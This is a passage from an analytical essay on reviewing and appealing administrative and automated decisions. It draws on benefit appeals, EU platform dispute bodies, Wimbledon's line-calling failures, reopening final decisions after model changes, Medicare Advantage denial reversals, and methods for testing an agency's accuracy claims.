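A tribunal may reverse a decision because it has evidence that the first officer never saw, so one that reverses two-thirds of the decisions it hears hasn't necessarily found a mistake in each. The Inspector General examined 100 American claims that succeeded at reconsideration and identified the main reason each one succeeded.

| Main reason | Claims |
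|---|---|
| New medical evidence | 63 |
| The reviewer took a different view | 13 |
| The claimant had moved into an older age group | 9 |
| The condition had lasted, or would last, twelve months | 8 |
| The claimant supplied information missing the first time | 5 |
| No change to the disputed start date | 2 |

One claimant was 54 when the state agency refused him. He had turned 55 by the time of the review, and the rules make it easier to qualify at that age. Nobody had made an error in his case. The 13 claims in which the reviewer took a different view come closest to the reasonable disagreements discussed earlier, although some may have involved errors.

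The figure for new evidence is probably too high, because the auditors chose that reason whenever new evidence had arrived and no other reason fitted. They also found that 78 of 100 unsuccessful claimants had sent new medical evidence, compared with 87 of the successful ones. So sending more documents does not guarantee success; they have to show something the file lacked.

At a hearing, the claimant is also a source of evidence. A form might record that the man with back pain can walk 200 metres. A judge could ask how long it takes him, whether he has to stop and how he feels afterwards, and learn that he then spends two hours lying down. His answers would also help her decide whether to believe him, which is hard to do from a form. Useful evidence can arrive late. In one of the Inspector General's cases, an Arizona man with arthritis, diabetes and other conditions lost twice on paper. After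 waiting 1,071 days, he won before a judge who had medical evidence that neither earlier examiner had seen.

British tribunals also decide PIP appeals afresh. They must ignore changes in a claimant's condition since the department's decision, but they can accept new evidence of what it was like then. Claimants getting worse while they wait can therefore explain some American reversals but shouldn't explain British ones. In both countries, the people who reach a hearing are also those who thought their case was worth pursuing.

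If much of a tribunal's advantage comes from talking to people, the agency could do some of that earlier. Its reviewer could telephone each back-pain claimant before confirming a refusal, tell them which evidence is missing and give them time to send it. This would cost more than reading the file but far less than a hearing. But the reviewer would still work for the agency, so claimants should keep the right to go to a tribunal.

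### Complaints against online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can complain to the platform, take the dispute to a certified outside body or go to court. Because a user may go to court at any stage, the order of these routes is less fixed than in the British system.

Most disputes end inside the platforms. According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through internal complaints by February 2026, and platforms had reversed about 30 per cent of them. No outside body could hear that many cases. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the largest, received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026.

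Appeals Centre Europe can judge a removed post only if the platform sends it. When a platform fails to do so in an eligible case, the Centre makes a *default decision* in the user's favour, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). In the period covered by this first report, November 2024 to August 2025, the Centre found for users in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. But RTÉ reported that about two-thirds of the decisions in users' favour were defaults. According to Dawn, YouTube sent no content, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about the platform.

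Defaults made up a larger share of the next set of decisions. The Centre decided more than 10,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, a period that partly overlaps the first, and saw the content in nearly 3,000 of them. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of those, RTÉ reports. More than 7,000 decisions were defaults, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Counting defaults as wins, users won almost 90 per cent of the disputes, but the Centre examined the merits of fewer than a third.

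The cases it did examine were also unusual. In about 1,400 of them, somebody had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. Euronews (2026) reports that the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70 per cent of these, which implies that it disagreed in roughly half of the remaining cases. User Rights, a German dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of its concluded proceedings, according to its own 2025 report. The two bodies hear different disputes, so the higher figure doesn't show that User Rights is a stricter reviewer than the Centre.

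These percentages don't measure whether platforms restored any posts or accounts. The Centre's rulings don't bind platforms, and a company that ignores a request for evidence may also ignore the ruling. Cooperation is particularly poor over suspended accounts. By the end of March 2026, the Centre had received the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide it in the vast majority of these cases.

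When a platform doesn't respond, it makes sense for an outside body to rule for the user by default, since the platform could otherwise win by withholding evidence. But a default ruling penalizes the platform only if it has consequences. A tribunal that finds for a benefit claimant because the agency sent no file can order the agency to pay her. If an outside body's ruling doesn't bind the platform, a suspended user who wins by default may have to start again in court, where a binding order costs much more to obtain. Outside bodies should therefore publish how many of their rulings platforms carried out, and count default rulings separately.

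### A top level that chooses its cases

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that began work in 2020. The Board selects a small number of cases from users' appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations on the underlying rules.

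The Board gives almost no one who appeals a second review. Its main value lies in changing rules that affect millions of posts, so its recommendations matter more than the number of users it helps. It had made 317 recommendations by its 2024 annual report. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, Meta had implemented, was implementing or said it already followed 74 per cent of them. Those Meta said it already followed shouldn't count as the Board's influence, and Meta may never finish the ones in progress. However, the Board requires proof before it records a recommendation as implemented, and it can point to definite changes, such as Meta's labels on AI-generated content.

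A benefits agency could deal with the fault in its treatment of back payments through a top level of review that hears only selected cases. A panel would choose one clear case, decide how the rule applies and publish its reasons, and lower reviewers would follow those reasons in the other 299 cases. The panel must be able to choose the case itself, because otherwise the agency could keep an awkward question from reaching the panel, as the department did in the Robodebt appeals by not challenging the rulings it lost.

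### Whether the decision takes effect during the review

Someone who wins an appeal after two years may already have lost her home. American courts have relied mostly on the constitutional guarantee of due process when considering whether a government must give people a hearing before it stops paying them.

New York City used to stop welfare payments before offering recipients a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because recipients had nothing else to live on and losing the income would make it harder for them to fight the decision. The Court required notice with reasons and a chance to speak in person before an impartial official, partly because many recipients could not argue well in writing. Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would respond by investigating new applicants at length before paying them anything.

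Six years later, the Court allowed the SSA to stop a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far a further safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administration.

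The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, that medical reports are fairly reliable evidence, and that a successful claimant gets back pay. The dissent pointed out that George Eldridge's family had lost their house and furniture after the payments stopped. His case is a good reason to look at a claimant's actual circumstances rather than assume that people on a particular benefit can manage without it. Congress later let people whose disability benefits stop on medical grounds keep receiving them until a judge decides, although they may have to repay the money if they lose.

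Both rulings concern benefits that someone already receives. Suppose the claimant with the old wages was already receiving benefits when the model stopped them. She has no other income, so she stands to lose a great deal. The wage record is unreliable, and a letter asking about it before payments stopped would probably have exposed the mistake. Checking her reply would take a clerk a few minutes. All three factors favour paying her until the agency has checked. The case of the claimant with back pain is closer. A proper assessment of his claim is expensive and may take months, but a paper review is also more likely to get it wrong.

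The cost of continuing payments during a review depends heavily on how long the review takes. In another invented example, 100 people appeal an agency's decision to stop their payments of $600 a month, and 30 of them are entitled to the money. If the agency pays everyone during the review, the added cost each month is what it pays the other 70, because it would owe the 30 their money anyway.

| Length of review | Paid to people who are not entitled |
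|---|---|
| 1 month | $42,000 |
| 4 months | $168,000 |
| 17 months | $714,000 |

An American reconsideration and hearing together take about seventeen months. Many agencies would refuse to keep paying benefits for that long, and claimants might decline the money for fear of having to repay it. A short first review makes continued payment affordable. The agency could pay everyone until the reconsideration ends, then keep paying people who show hardship and have an arguable case. It could also offer hardship payments to new applicants, who have no existing benefit to continue.

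Other automated decisions need the same comparison of harms. If a platform decides to close a driver's account over low ratings, it should usually let him keep working until someone has reviewed the decision, because closing the account ends his income at once and a few more trips do little damage. If a passenger has accused him of assault, the platform has good reason to suspend him before the review, but it should then review the case within days.

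## Deciding when a decision becomes final

Suppose the man with back pain loses at both the agency and the tribunal. He still thinks both were wrong, and he may be right. The agency can never close his file if he can keep asking for reviews, but if he can't, he may permanently lose the benefit because of a mistake. An appeal system therefore needs a rule for when a decision becomes final, with some exceptions for decisions that later turn out to be badly wrong.

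### The argument for stopping

In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains finality by imagining a game whose players at first keep their own score and then appoint a scorer whose rulings nobody can challenge. The scorer can still be wrong, because he has a duty to apply the same scoring rule as before. A spectator who says that a goal shouldn't have counted may therefore be right, although the goal stands. Hart contrasts this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says, so he cannot make a mistake. Hart adds that players can put up with some wrong rulings, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough, they are no longer playing the original game.

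On this view, a final refusal means only that the agency won't look at the claim again. It doesn't prove that the claimant was ineligible. This matters if the agency trains its next model on past decisions, because every uncorrected mistake would enter the data as a correct answer.

*Brown v. Allen* (1953) concerned whether federal courts could re-examine objections that state courts had already rejected. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that if there were a higher court, it would reverse many of the Supreme Court's rulings too. He said of himself and his fellow justices, "we are infallible only because we are final". He also feared that a flood of worthless petitions would bury the occasional good one.

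Paul Bator, a Harvard law professor, argued in a 1963 article, *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners*, that if the chance of a mistake by the first court justifies a second review, the chance of a mistake by the second court justifies a third, and so on without end. He thought a later court should instead ask whether the earlier process had given the prisoner a full and fair opportunity to make his case. He also objected that endless review uses up judges' time, and that a judge may take less care over her work if she knows somebody else will always redo it.

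Arithmetic supports Bator, because when each reviewer decides afresh, the number of wrong final decisions depends only on the last reviewer's accuracy. If ten reviewers, each right 85 per cent of the time, decided the same 1,000 appeals one after another, the last would get about 150 wrong, as would the first, though not necessarily the same ones.

Bator's argument against further review works only if each reviewer has the same evidence and ability as the last. It is a strong reason to refuse a third opinion on the same file, but a weak reason to refuse to consider an important document that no reviewer has seen.

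A more basic objection is that finality protects institutions rather than the people they have wronged. Most of the burdens Bator listed fall on courts, while the prisoner suffers the harm of an uncorrected mistake. A fair opportunity is also little use to someone whose best evidence didn't exist yet. DNA tests have cleared hundreds of American prisoners, many of whom had already lost their appeals. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, shared many of Bator's concerns but argued in *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970) that courts should usually hear a prisoner again if he had a plausible claim of innocence. This seems a better rule than asking only about the earlier process, because it reopens the cases where another look is most likely to change the result.

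Finality can also protect individuals. A claimant who wins needs to know that she can spend the money without the agency reversing the decision three years later.

### How an agency reopens old cases

A refusal by the US Social Security Administration becomes final if the claimant doesn't appeal within 60 days and has no good reason for missing the deadline, such as a serious illness. The agency's regulations still allow it to reopen the case, but the grounds narrow over time. The table gives the main grounds for disability insurance, which people earn through past work, and for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports disabled and older people with very little money.

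| Time since the notice of the first decision | Disability insurance | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | Any reason | Any reason |
| 12 months to 2 years | Good cause | Good cause |
| 2 to 4 years | Good cause | Fraud or similar fault |
| More than 4 years | Fraud or similar fault; an error that is plain from the original evidence, if the decision went against the claimant; a few special events | Fraud or similar fault |

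"Good cause" means new and material evidence, a clerical error in calculating the benefit, or a mistake that is clear from the original evidence alone.

Suppose that on 1 March 2026 the Administration refused disability insurance to the claimant with the old wages, and she did not appeal. If she finds her termination letter in February 2027, the agency can reopen the case for any reason. If she finds it in 2029, the agency can still reopen the case because the letter counts as new evidence. If she finds it in 2031, she is too late. But if the letter was in the agency's file all along and an officer overlooked it, the agency can correct the refusal even in 2031. Each side therefore bears the risk of delay for the evidence it held, which seems fair.

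The shorter SSI period is harder to defend from a claimant's point of view, because it gives the poorest people the least time to find new evidence. But it also helps them by limiting how far back the agency can go when it reopens a case to withdraw an award and ask for the money back.

The regulations let the agency reopen a case but don't generally oblige it to. In *Califano v. Sanders* (1977), the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't review a refusal to reopen unless the claimant raises a constitutional objection. Correcting an old mistake therefore depends largely on whether the agency that made it is willing to reopen the case. An agency that wants people to trust its reopening procedure should have each request decided by an officer who didn't make the original decision, and should give reasons when it refuses.

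A person may also file a new claim. The Administration can decline to hear a claim that raises the same issue on the same facts for a period that a final decision already covers. It can't use that rule against a claim about later months, because the person's condition may have worsened. The man with back pain can therefore apply again next year and perhaps succeed, but the new award won't normally pay him for the period already decided.

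### A wrong penalty and a final result

Football rarely reopens a finished match, even when an official body later finds that the referee was wrong. In May 2026, Hearts led the Scottish league with two rounds left, and Celtic were drawing 2–2 at Motherwell in stoppage time. The ball came at Motherwell's Sam Nicholson, who had an arm raised, and the referee, John Beaton, let play continue. The video assistant referee, Andrew Dallas, told Beaton that the ball "definitely hits his hand", and Beaton gave a penalty after watching the replay. Celtic scored in the 99th minute, so they were one point behind Hearts instead of three when the two teams met on the last day. Celtic won that match 3–1 and took the title. Without the penalty, they would have needed to win by three goals, according to STV Sport's *Willie Collum*.

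A Scottish Football Association panel reviewed such incidents every week. Scottish FA rules gave it five members, but the record of this case shows only three votes. The panel decided by two votes to one that Beaton had been right to let play continue and that the VAR should not have intervened. It rated the decision 5 out of 5 for difficulty, meaning that all referees would struggle with it. Scottish FA records show unanimous support for the final decision in each of the other 13 incidents reviewed that week. The league result stood. Nemzeti Sport's *Már van róla papír* (2026) explained that the finding on the penalty gave Hearts no grounds for a protest.

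One changed vote would have reversed the finding. Willie Collum, Scotland's head of referees, also said publicly that the penalty was correct. The dispute looks less like a correctable error than a reasonable disagreement, and few appeal systems would reopen a final decision over a reasonable disagreement.

Even if everyone had agreed that the penalty was wrong, it would have been hard to undo. Celtic might have played the last match differently if they had needed three goals. The penalty was also not the only disputed decision in the title race. Days earlier, the panel had found, again by two votes to one, that Hearts should have had a penalty, according to the Scottish FA's *KMI Panel Outcomes* (2026). Correcting only one of the mistakes would have produced a table that matched neither the matches as played nor as they should have been.

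The finding confirmed that Hearts' complaint had some substance. It also identified the VAR's decision to intervene as the mistake, which referee trainers could use. In England, the equivalent panel's verdicts affect referees' bonuses. But publishing a verdict on a named official is risky when people are angry. Sky Sports reported that police were already protecting Beaton because someone had leaked his personal details online.

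The finding did not spare Derek McInnes, then the Hearts coach, who had complained loudest and called the penalty decision "actually quite disgusting". In July the association banned him from the touchline for four matches, one of them suspended, according to AP's *Rangers’ new manager McInnes gets 4-match ban for calling Celtic penalty decision* (2026). His new club, Rangers, said that he had criticised the decision, not the officials' integrity, and that it would appeal. A governing body can reasonably punish abuse of referees, but punishing a complaint about a decision looks bad after its own panel has voted that the decision was wrong.

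The association scrapped the panel in August 2026. STV Sport's *Scottish FA scrap KMI panel in favour of manager and captain meetings* (2026) reports that clubs took part voluntarily and that Dundee United had withdrawn in February 2025 over concerns about the panel's purpose and impact. Head Topics' *Premier League KMI Panel logs joint-record six on-field errors in one weekend*, an AI-assisted rewrite of other outlets' reports, says the clubs had become frustrated with how members voted, but this is weak evidence for the motive. Collum will reportedly chair the meetings that replace the panel. Managers will be able to question him directly, but they will get an explanation from the head of the referees instead of an independent vote, and he had defended the penalty that the panel found wrong.

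A benefits agency has much less excuse for finding that a decision was wrong without providing a remedy. Paying a claimant what the agency owed her in 2026 takes nothing from any other claimant, whereas Celtic's title came at Hearts' expense. Decisions should be hardest to reverse when other people have relied on them. If an employer wrongly rejected an applicant and has since hired someone else, it probably shouldn't dismiss the new employee, but it can compensate the applicant or guarantee her an interview for the next vacancy.

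### When tennis made the machine's call final

Tennis players used to be able to challenge a line judge's call, and a camera system then reviewed it and made the final decision. At Wimbledon since 2025, the cameras have made the first call, and players can't challenge it.

This is sensible while the system works. Suppose, for illustration, that the system is right on 99 per cent of close balls and the umpire on 90 per cent. By the earlier formula for a disagreeing reviewer, an umpire who disagreed with the system would be right only about 8 per cent of the time, so letting him overrule it would add mistakes.

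On 6 July 2025, somebody "inadvertently deactivated" Wimbledon's automated line-calling system for three points on Centre Court, according to the chief executive quoted in The Star's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech that replaced* (2025). Sonay Kartal hit a ball clearly beyond the baseline, and the system made no call. The point should have given her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, a 5–4 lead in the first set. Instead, the umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point, and Kartal won the game to lead 5–4 herself, as Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* describes. "They stole the game from me," Pavlyuchenkova said, though she later won the match.

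The club said that Helwerth had followed the established process. Television replays showed that the ball was well out, MyJoyOnline reports, but the umpire had no procedure for consulting them. Replaying the point gave Kartal a second chance at a point she had already lost, though it may have seemed neutral.

Two days later, in a match between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system called "fault" in the middle of a rally after Fritz hit a forehand well inside the line. It was apparently still tracking his serve, according to Elliot in *Wimbledon suffers another AI technology malfunction as ball wrongly called a fault*. The mistake was obvious, so the umpire stopped play at once and again ordered a replay. The failure in Kartal's match was more dangerous because a system that is switched off makes no calls, and no call normally means the ball was in.

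Wimbledon dealt with that cause within days by removing operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually, as eNCA reports in *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder*. In 2026 it also began showing "out" and "fault" on the scoreboards of all courts. The US Open put red lights on the net posts of its two main courts that year, as Dickson (2026) describes in *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*. These signals help players who can't hear a call, but they wouldn't by themselves reveal that the system was off.

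Wimbledon's other change in 2026 was video review, which Pavlyuchenkova had asked for. Players can request as many reviews as they like of certain judgements by the umpire, such as whether a ball bounced twice (Sky Sports, *Wimbledon video review technology will be available on six courts*). They still can't challenge an electronic line call (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026), which is the kind of call that caused the row.

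Video review has also shown why the deadline for an objection matters. At Indian Wells in 2026, Jack Draper raised his hands during a rally because he thought a ball had gone out. Daniil Medvedev played on, lost the rally and only then complained that the gesture had hindered him. The umpire gave Medvedev the point. The Indian Express' *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (2026) argues that Medvedev would not have complained if he had won the rally. A player who can wait for the outcome before objecting gets two chances to win. The benefit claimant doesn't have this advantage because she can't object to a refusal before she receives it.

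The system failed again in June 2026, when part of the Wimbledon qualifying venue lost power. Organisers suspended sixteen matches, according to bluewin's *Les matches des qualifs interrompus par une panne insolite*, and play resumed about an hour later. CNA's *Line calling system glitch halts play at baking hot Wimbledon qualifying* reports that the spoken "out" calls had temporarily stopped two days earlier. Stopping play was probably fairer than having umpires guess, but it meant the tournament could not run without the system. Cricket has a written rule that keeps the match going. Under ICC's *Decision Review System (DRS) and Third Umpire Protocol*, if the television umpire temporarily can't respond, a white light stays on to alert the on-field umpires, who then make the decision themselves.

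### When an automated answer may be final

An agency can make a few of its automated decisions final, as tennis does with electronic line calls. The dispute must be about something with an agreed right answer, tests must show that the system gets it right more often than any reviewer the agency could provide, and the person affected must have no relevant evidence that the system lacks. A line call can meet all three conditions, and so can adding up twelve payslips, provided the claimant may still dispute what is on them. A model's assessment of whether someone's back pain prevents him from working meets none of them.

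A system should be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. The French Open still uses line judges, and its organisers say electronic calling is less reliable on clay than on grass or hard courts. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) tests systems for accuracy and reliability, and also tests them in match play. It has limited one system's approval to hard courts (*PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status*, 2026), and its certificate for another names the software version tested (*Rigour Tennis ELC Live*, 2025). An agency should likewise treat a system's answers as final only for the version and kind of case it has tested.

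It also needs a fallback for failures, and the tennis cases suggest what to put in it:

- The system should report that it has failed. If a database doesn't respond, the model must not read the missing answer as "no record found" and refuse the claim.
- The agency should name in advance who decides during a failure and what evidence that person may use. Helwerth needed the replay that television viewers could see.
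- The temporary result should do as little harm as possible. Tennis players can wait an hour, but a claimant may not be able to wait a month for money, so the agency should keep paying existing claimants at the old rate until the system works again.
- Anyone whose decision the system made while it was faulty should get a new one without having to ask. Finality shouldn't attach to an answer that the system was in no condition to give.

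### Whether a new model justifies reopening old cases

In an earlier example, a model refused a claim in April, and a retrained version would have granted it in June. If the April refusal has become final, should the agency reopen it?

The new result alone isn't a good enough reason to reopen the April refusal, since the July version might refuse the claim again. If every retraining were grounds to reopen earlier decisions, no refusal would ever be final. That would be Bator's endless review, only cheaper and faster. The agency should ask whether the April decision was wrong given the rules and facts at the time.

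Existing law makes a similar distinction. The Social Security Administration does not treat a change in its interpretation of the law as good cause, on its own, for reopening a decision. Britain's benefits department can correct an "official error" at any time, but the definition excludes errors of law that only a later court or tribunal ruling reveals. Without such limits, each new ruling could reopen years of closed cases. But the limits hurt people who accepted an unlawful refusal because they trusted the agency. They are reasonable when officials applied a rule that seemed sound at the time, but much harder to defend when officials had good reason to know it was not, as with Robodebt's income averaging.

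The table applies this reasoning to changes in a model.

| What the agency changed | What should happen to final refusals |
|---|---|
| It fixed code that broke the rule in force, such as the treatment of back payments as monthly income | Reopen every case the fault could have changed, without a time limit |
| It found that a supplier had sent incorrect data | Recalculate with the right data and reopen if the result changes |
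| It retrained the model and made it more accurate | Use the new model to choose old cases for a person to check, within the normal reopening period |
| It raised the income limit or lowered the cutoff as a matter of policy | Leave them, and invite people to apply again |
| It changed a rule because a court found it unlawful | Reopen if officials knew or should have known of the fault; otherwise follow the statute |

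(Finding and repaying everyone a fault has affected is a task for the next section.)

A more accurate model can pick out old refusals worth checking, but it should not reverse them itself. Suppose 10,000 refusals have become final and 95 per cent of them were right. The agency builds a new model that would decide 97 per cent of the same cases correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the old ones. It would grant 485 of the 500 claims wrongly refused, but also 285 of the 9,500 rightly refused. Only 63 per cent of the 770 refusals it would reverse were wrong, so reversing them all automatically would pay 285 people who don't qualify. At 45 minutes each, a person could check the 770 cases in about 578 hours, compared with 7,500 hours for all 10,000. Two models trained on much the same records will probably share some errors, in which case the new one will miss more of the wrong refusals.

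The agency could run the same test on the claims it granted, and would find some that the new model would have refused. It should not demand that money back from claimants who told the truth, because they have spent it on rent and the agency chose the model that approved their claims. This protection should not cover fraud, because somebody who deceived the agency had no right to rely on its decision. For honest claimants, the agency can apply the new assessment to future payments, after giving notice and a chance to appeal.

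## Reading appeal results and repairing the system

Claimants appealed 1,000 of the benefits agency's 10,000 refusals, and its reviewers changed 400 of those 1,000. That is 40 per cent of the appealed refusals and 4 per cent of all refusals, but neither figure is the agency's error rate. A critic who used the first figure would be assuming that the appealed refusals are typical, and the agency would be assuming that the other 9,000 were all correct if it used the second. Both figures also count every reversal as a mistake by the agency, although some reversals rest on new evidence and reviewers can be wrong too.

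### Medicare Advantage denials

Private Medicare Advantage plans often require *prior authorisation*, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

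That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed about 9 per cent of all their denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. If those were all correct, and every reversal fixed a mistake, about 9 per cent of denials were wrong. If insurers were wrong as often in those cases as in the appealed ones, the figure would be about 81 per cent. The data can't show which figure is closer to the truth. KFF adds that some of the reversed denials may have happened only because the doctor's first request lacked the required documents.

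A high reversal rate can also reflect a generous second review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a suggestion by the health department's inspector general that automatic outside review of upheld denials may encourage Medicare Advantage plans to examine appeals more closely. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67 per cent of the standard denials appealed in Medicare Advantage. They reversed 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. An insurer could make its reversal rate look better by rejecting more appeals.

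The fall from 80.7 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2025 doesn't show that first decisions improved. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate a participation rate from the 2025 data.

Appeal results differ widely by type of care, which overall averages do not show. The HHS inspector general's report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. For long-term care hospitals, insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed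 denials, according to the inspector general's report *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The government has not routinely collected these figures by type of service, although KFF says it began a pilot in 2026.

### What is known about the algorithm's part

One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers processed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials on appeal. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group and developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care.

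The evidence doesn't establish that the tool caused the denials. The inspector general's figures cover whether patients could enter a facility, whereas the best-known reporting on nH Predict covers how long they could stay. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which said managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the tool's projection. UnitedHealth says the tool is only "a guide". The inspector general was concerned about whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

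A lawsuit may eventually provide better evidence. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. In their original complaint, they treated a reversal rate above 90 per cent as the tool's error rate, the mistake described above. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of their request for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs need records of individual cases that show what the tool predicted, what the clinician decided and whether the two ever differed.

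### Using reversals to test a claim of accuracy

Appeals can sometimes prove that a claim about a system's accuracy is false, but they can't measure that accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, set out a method for testing such claims on platforms that remove users' posts. The three work at Meta. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how often the method would catch a false claim in practice.

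Suppose the benefits agency announces before the year begins that at least 98 per cent of its refusals will be right on the evidence in the file. If it refuses 10,000 claims, it can make at most 200 mistakes and still meet that standard. Reviewers later reverse 400 refusals. In 50 of those cases the claimant supplied new evidence, so the reversal doesn't show that the agency misjudged the original file. The agency sets those cases aside, leaving 350 reversals.

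Some of the 350 reversals may be mistakes. The agency gives the original files to other assessors without telling them how the appeals ended, and they find that 10 per cent of the reversals were wrong. The other 315 refusals were therefore wrong, so at most 96.85 per cent of the refusals can have been right, which is below the claimed 98 per cent.

In general, let *D* be the number of decisions, *R* the number of reversals on the original evidence, *e* the share of those reversals that were mistaken, and *b* the error rate the organisation said it would not exceed. The claim fails if:

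(1 − *e*)*R* / *D* > *b*

It doesn't matter here that people who appeal are unrepresentative. There would still be 315 mistakes even if every wrongly refused claimant had appealed, and any mistakes among the other refusals would only make the agency's record worse. The agency also doesn't have to wait for the last appeal. If 10 per cent of reversals are mistaken, the claim has failed by the 223rd reversal.

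The agency might dispute the 10 per cent, especially if the assessors rechecked only a sample. But for its claim to be true, about 43 per cent of the 350 reversals would have to be mistaken, leaving about 200 correct. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

The 350 reversals must all concern refusals from the same 10,000, whenever the appeals ended, and the agency must count each refusal only once. Reviewers must also have applied the same standard as the first decision-maker. If they gave every claimant the benefit of the doubt, a reversal wouldn't show that the refusal broke the agency's own rules.

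The 98 per cent figure must also come from a source other than the appeals. If the agency defined accuracy as the share of refusals that were not overturned, it could raise the figure by rejecting appeals, and no number of reversals could contradict it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act permits platforms to define accuracy this way. The Act also doesn't require platforms to commit to a target in advance, so at present there is often no claim for the method to test.

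Comparing reversals with an audit's upper limit on wrong refusals, instead of with a target, wouldn't show an agency that its model had become less accurate. Suppose an audit of a random sample puts the number of wrong refusals at no more than 400. If the model gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the limit might rise to 800, and reversals would probably stay below it. Reversals above the limit would suggest a fault in the audit or the records.

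### The refusals nobody appealed

Passing the test proves very little. If reviewers had reversed only 150 refusals, the agency's claim of 98 per cent might be true, or wrongly refused claimants might not have appealed. If only 150 of the 10,000 claimants had been allowed to appeal, the claim would have passed the test however bad the model was. Agarwal and colleagues want organisations to report such a result as "uninformative" instead of as a pass. Reviewers would also reverse few refusals if they misread the rules in the same way as the model.

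So the agency knows of at least 315 wrong refusals, but anywhere from none to all of the 9,000 refusals that nobody appealed could also be wrong. It can narrow that range by checking a random sample of those files. If it checks 300 and finds that 15 were wrong, its best estimate for the 9,000 is 450, and the true number is probably between about 275 and 725. The checkers should contact claimants as well as read the files, because they can't tell from a file alone that a wage record is out of date.

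Appeals reveal even less about people whom the agency wrongly paid, since they have no reason to complain. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, give this as one reason not to judge an agency by its appeals. Another is that circumstances unrelated to the quality of a decision affect who appeals. For example, being in detention affects how likely an immigrant is to appeal a judge's order.

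### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random checks can mislead too, if the agency decides what counts as an error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears disputes over veterans' benefits. From 1998, a team of its staff attorneys checked some of its judges' draft opinions. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that she could correct the draft. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce *remands*, cases that a higher court sends back for the Board to decide again.

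*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tested whether attorneys' review of draft decisions at the Board of Veterans' Appeals worked. The Board chose between 5 and 10 per cent of drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should, on average, have differed only in the review. If the attorneys were catching serious errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the court should have sent fewer back. In records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, the review had no appreciable effect on either.

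The Board of Veterans' Appeals told Congress that between 91 and 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) explains that the attorneys who checked the decisions used an extremely lenient standard for counting errors. When veterans appealed decisions in which the attorneys had found no error, the court still sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time.

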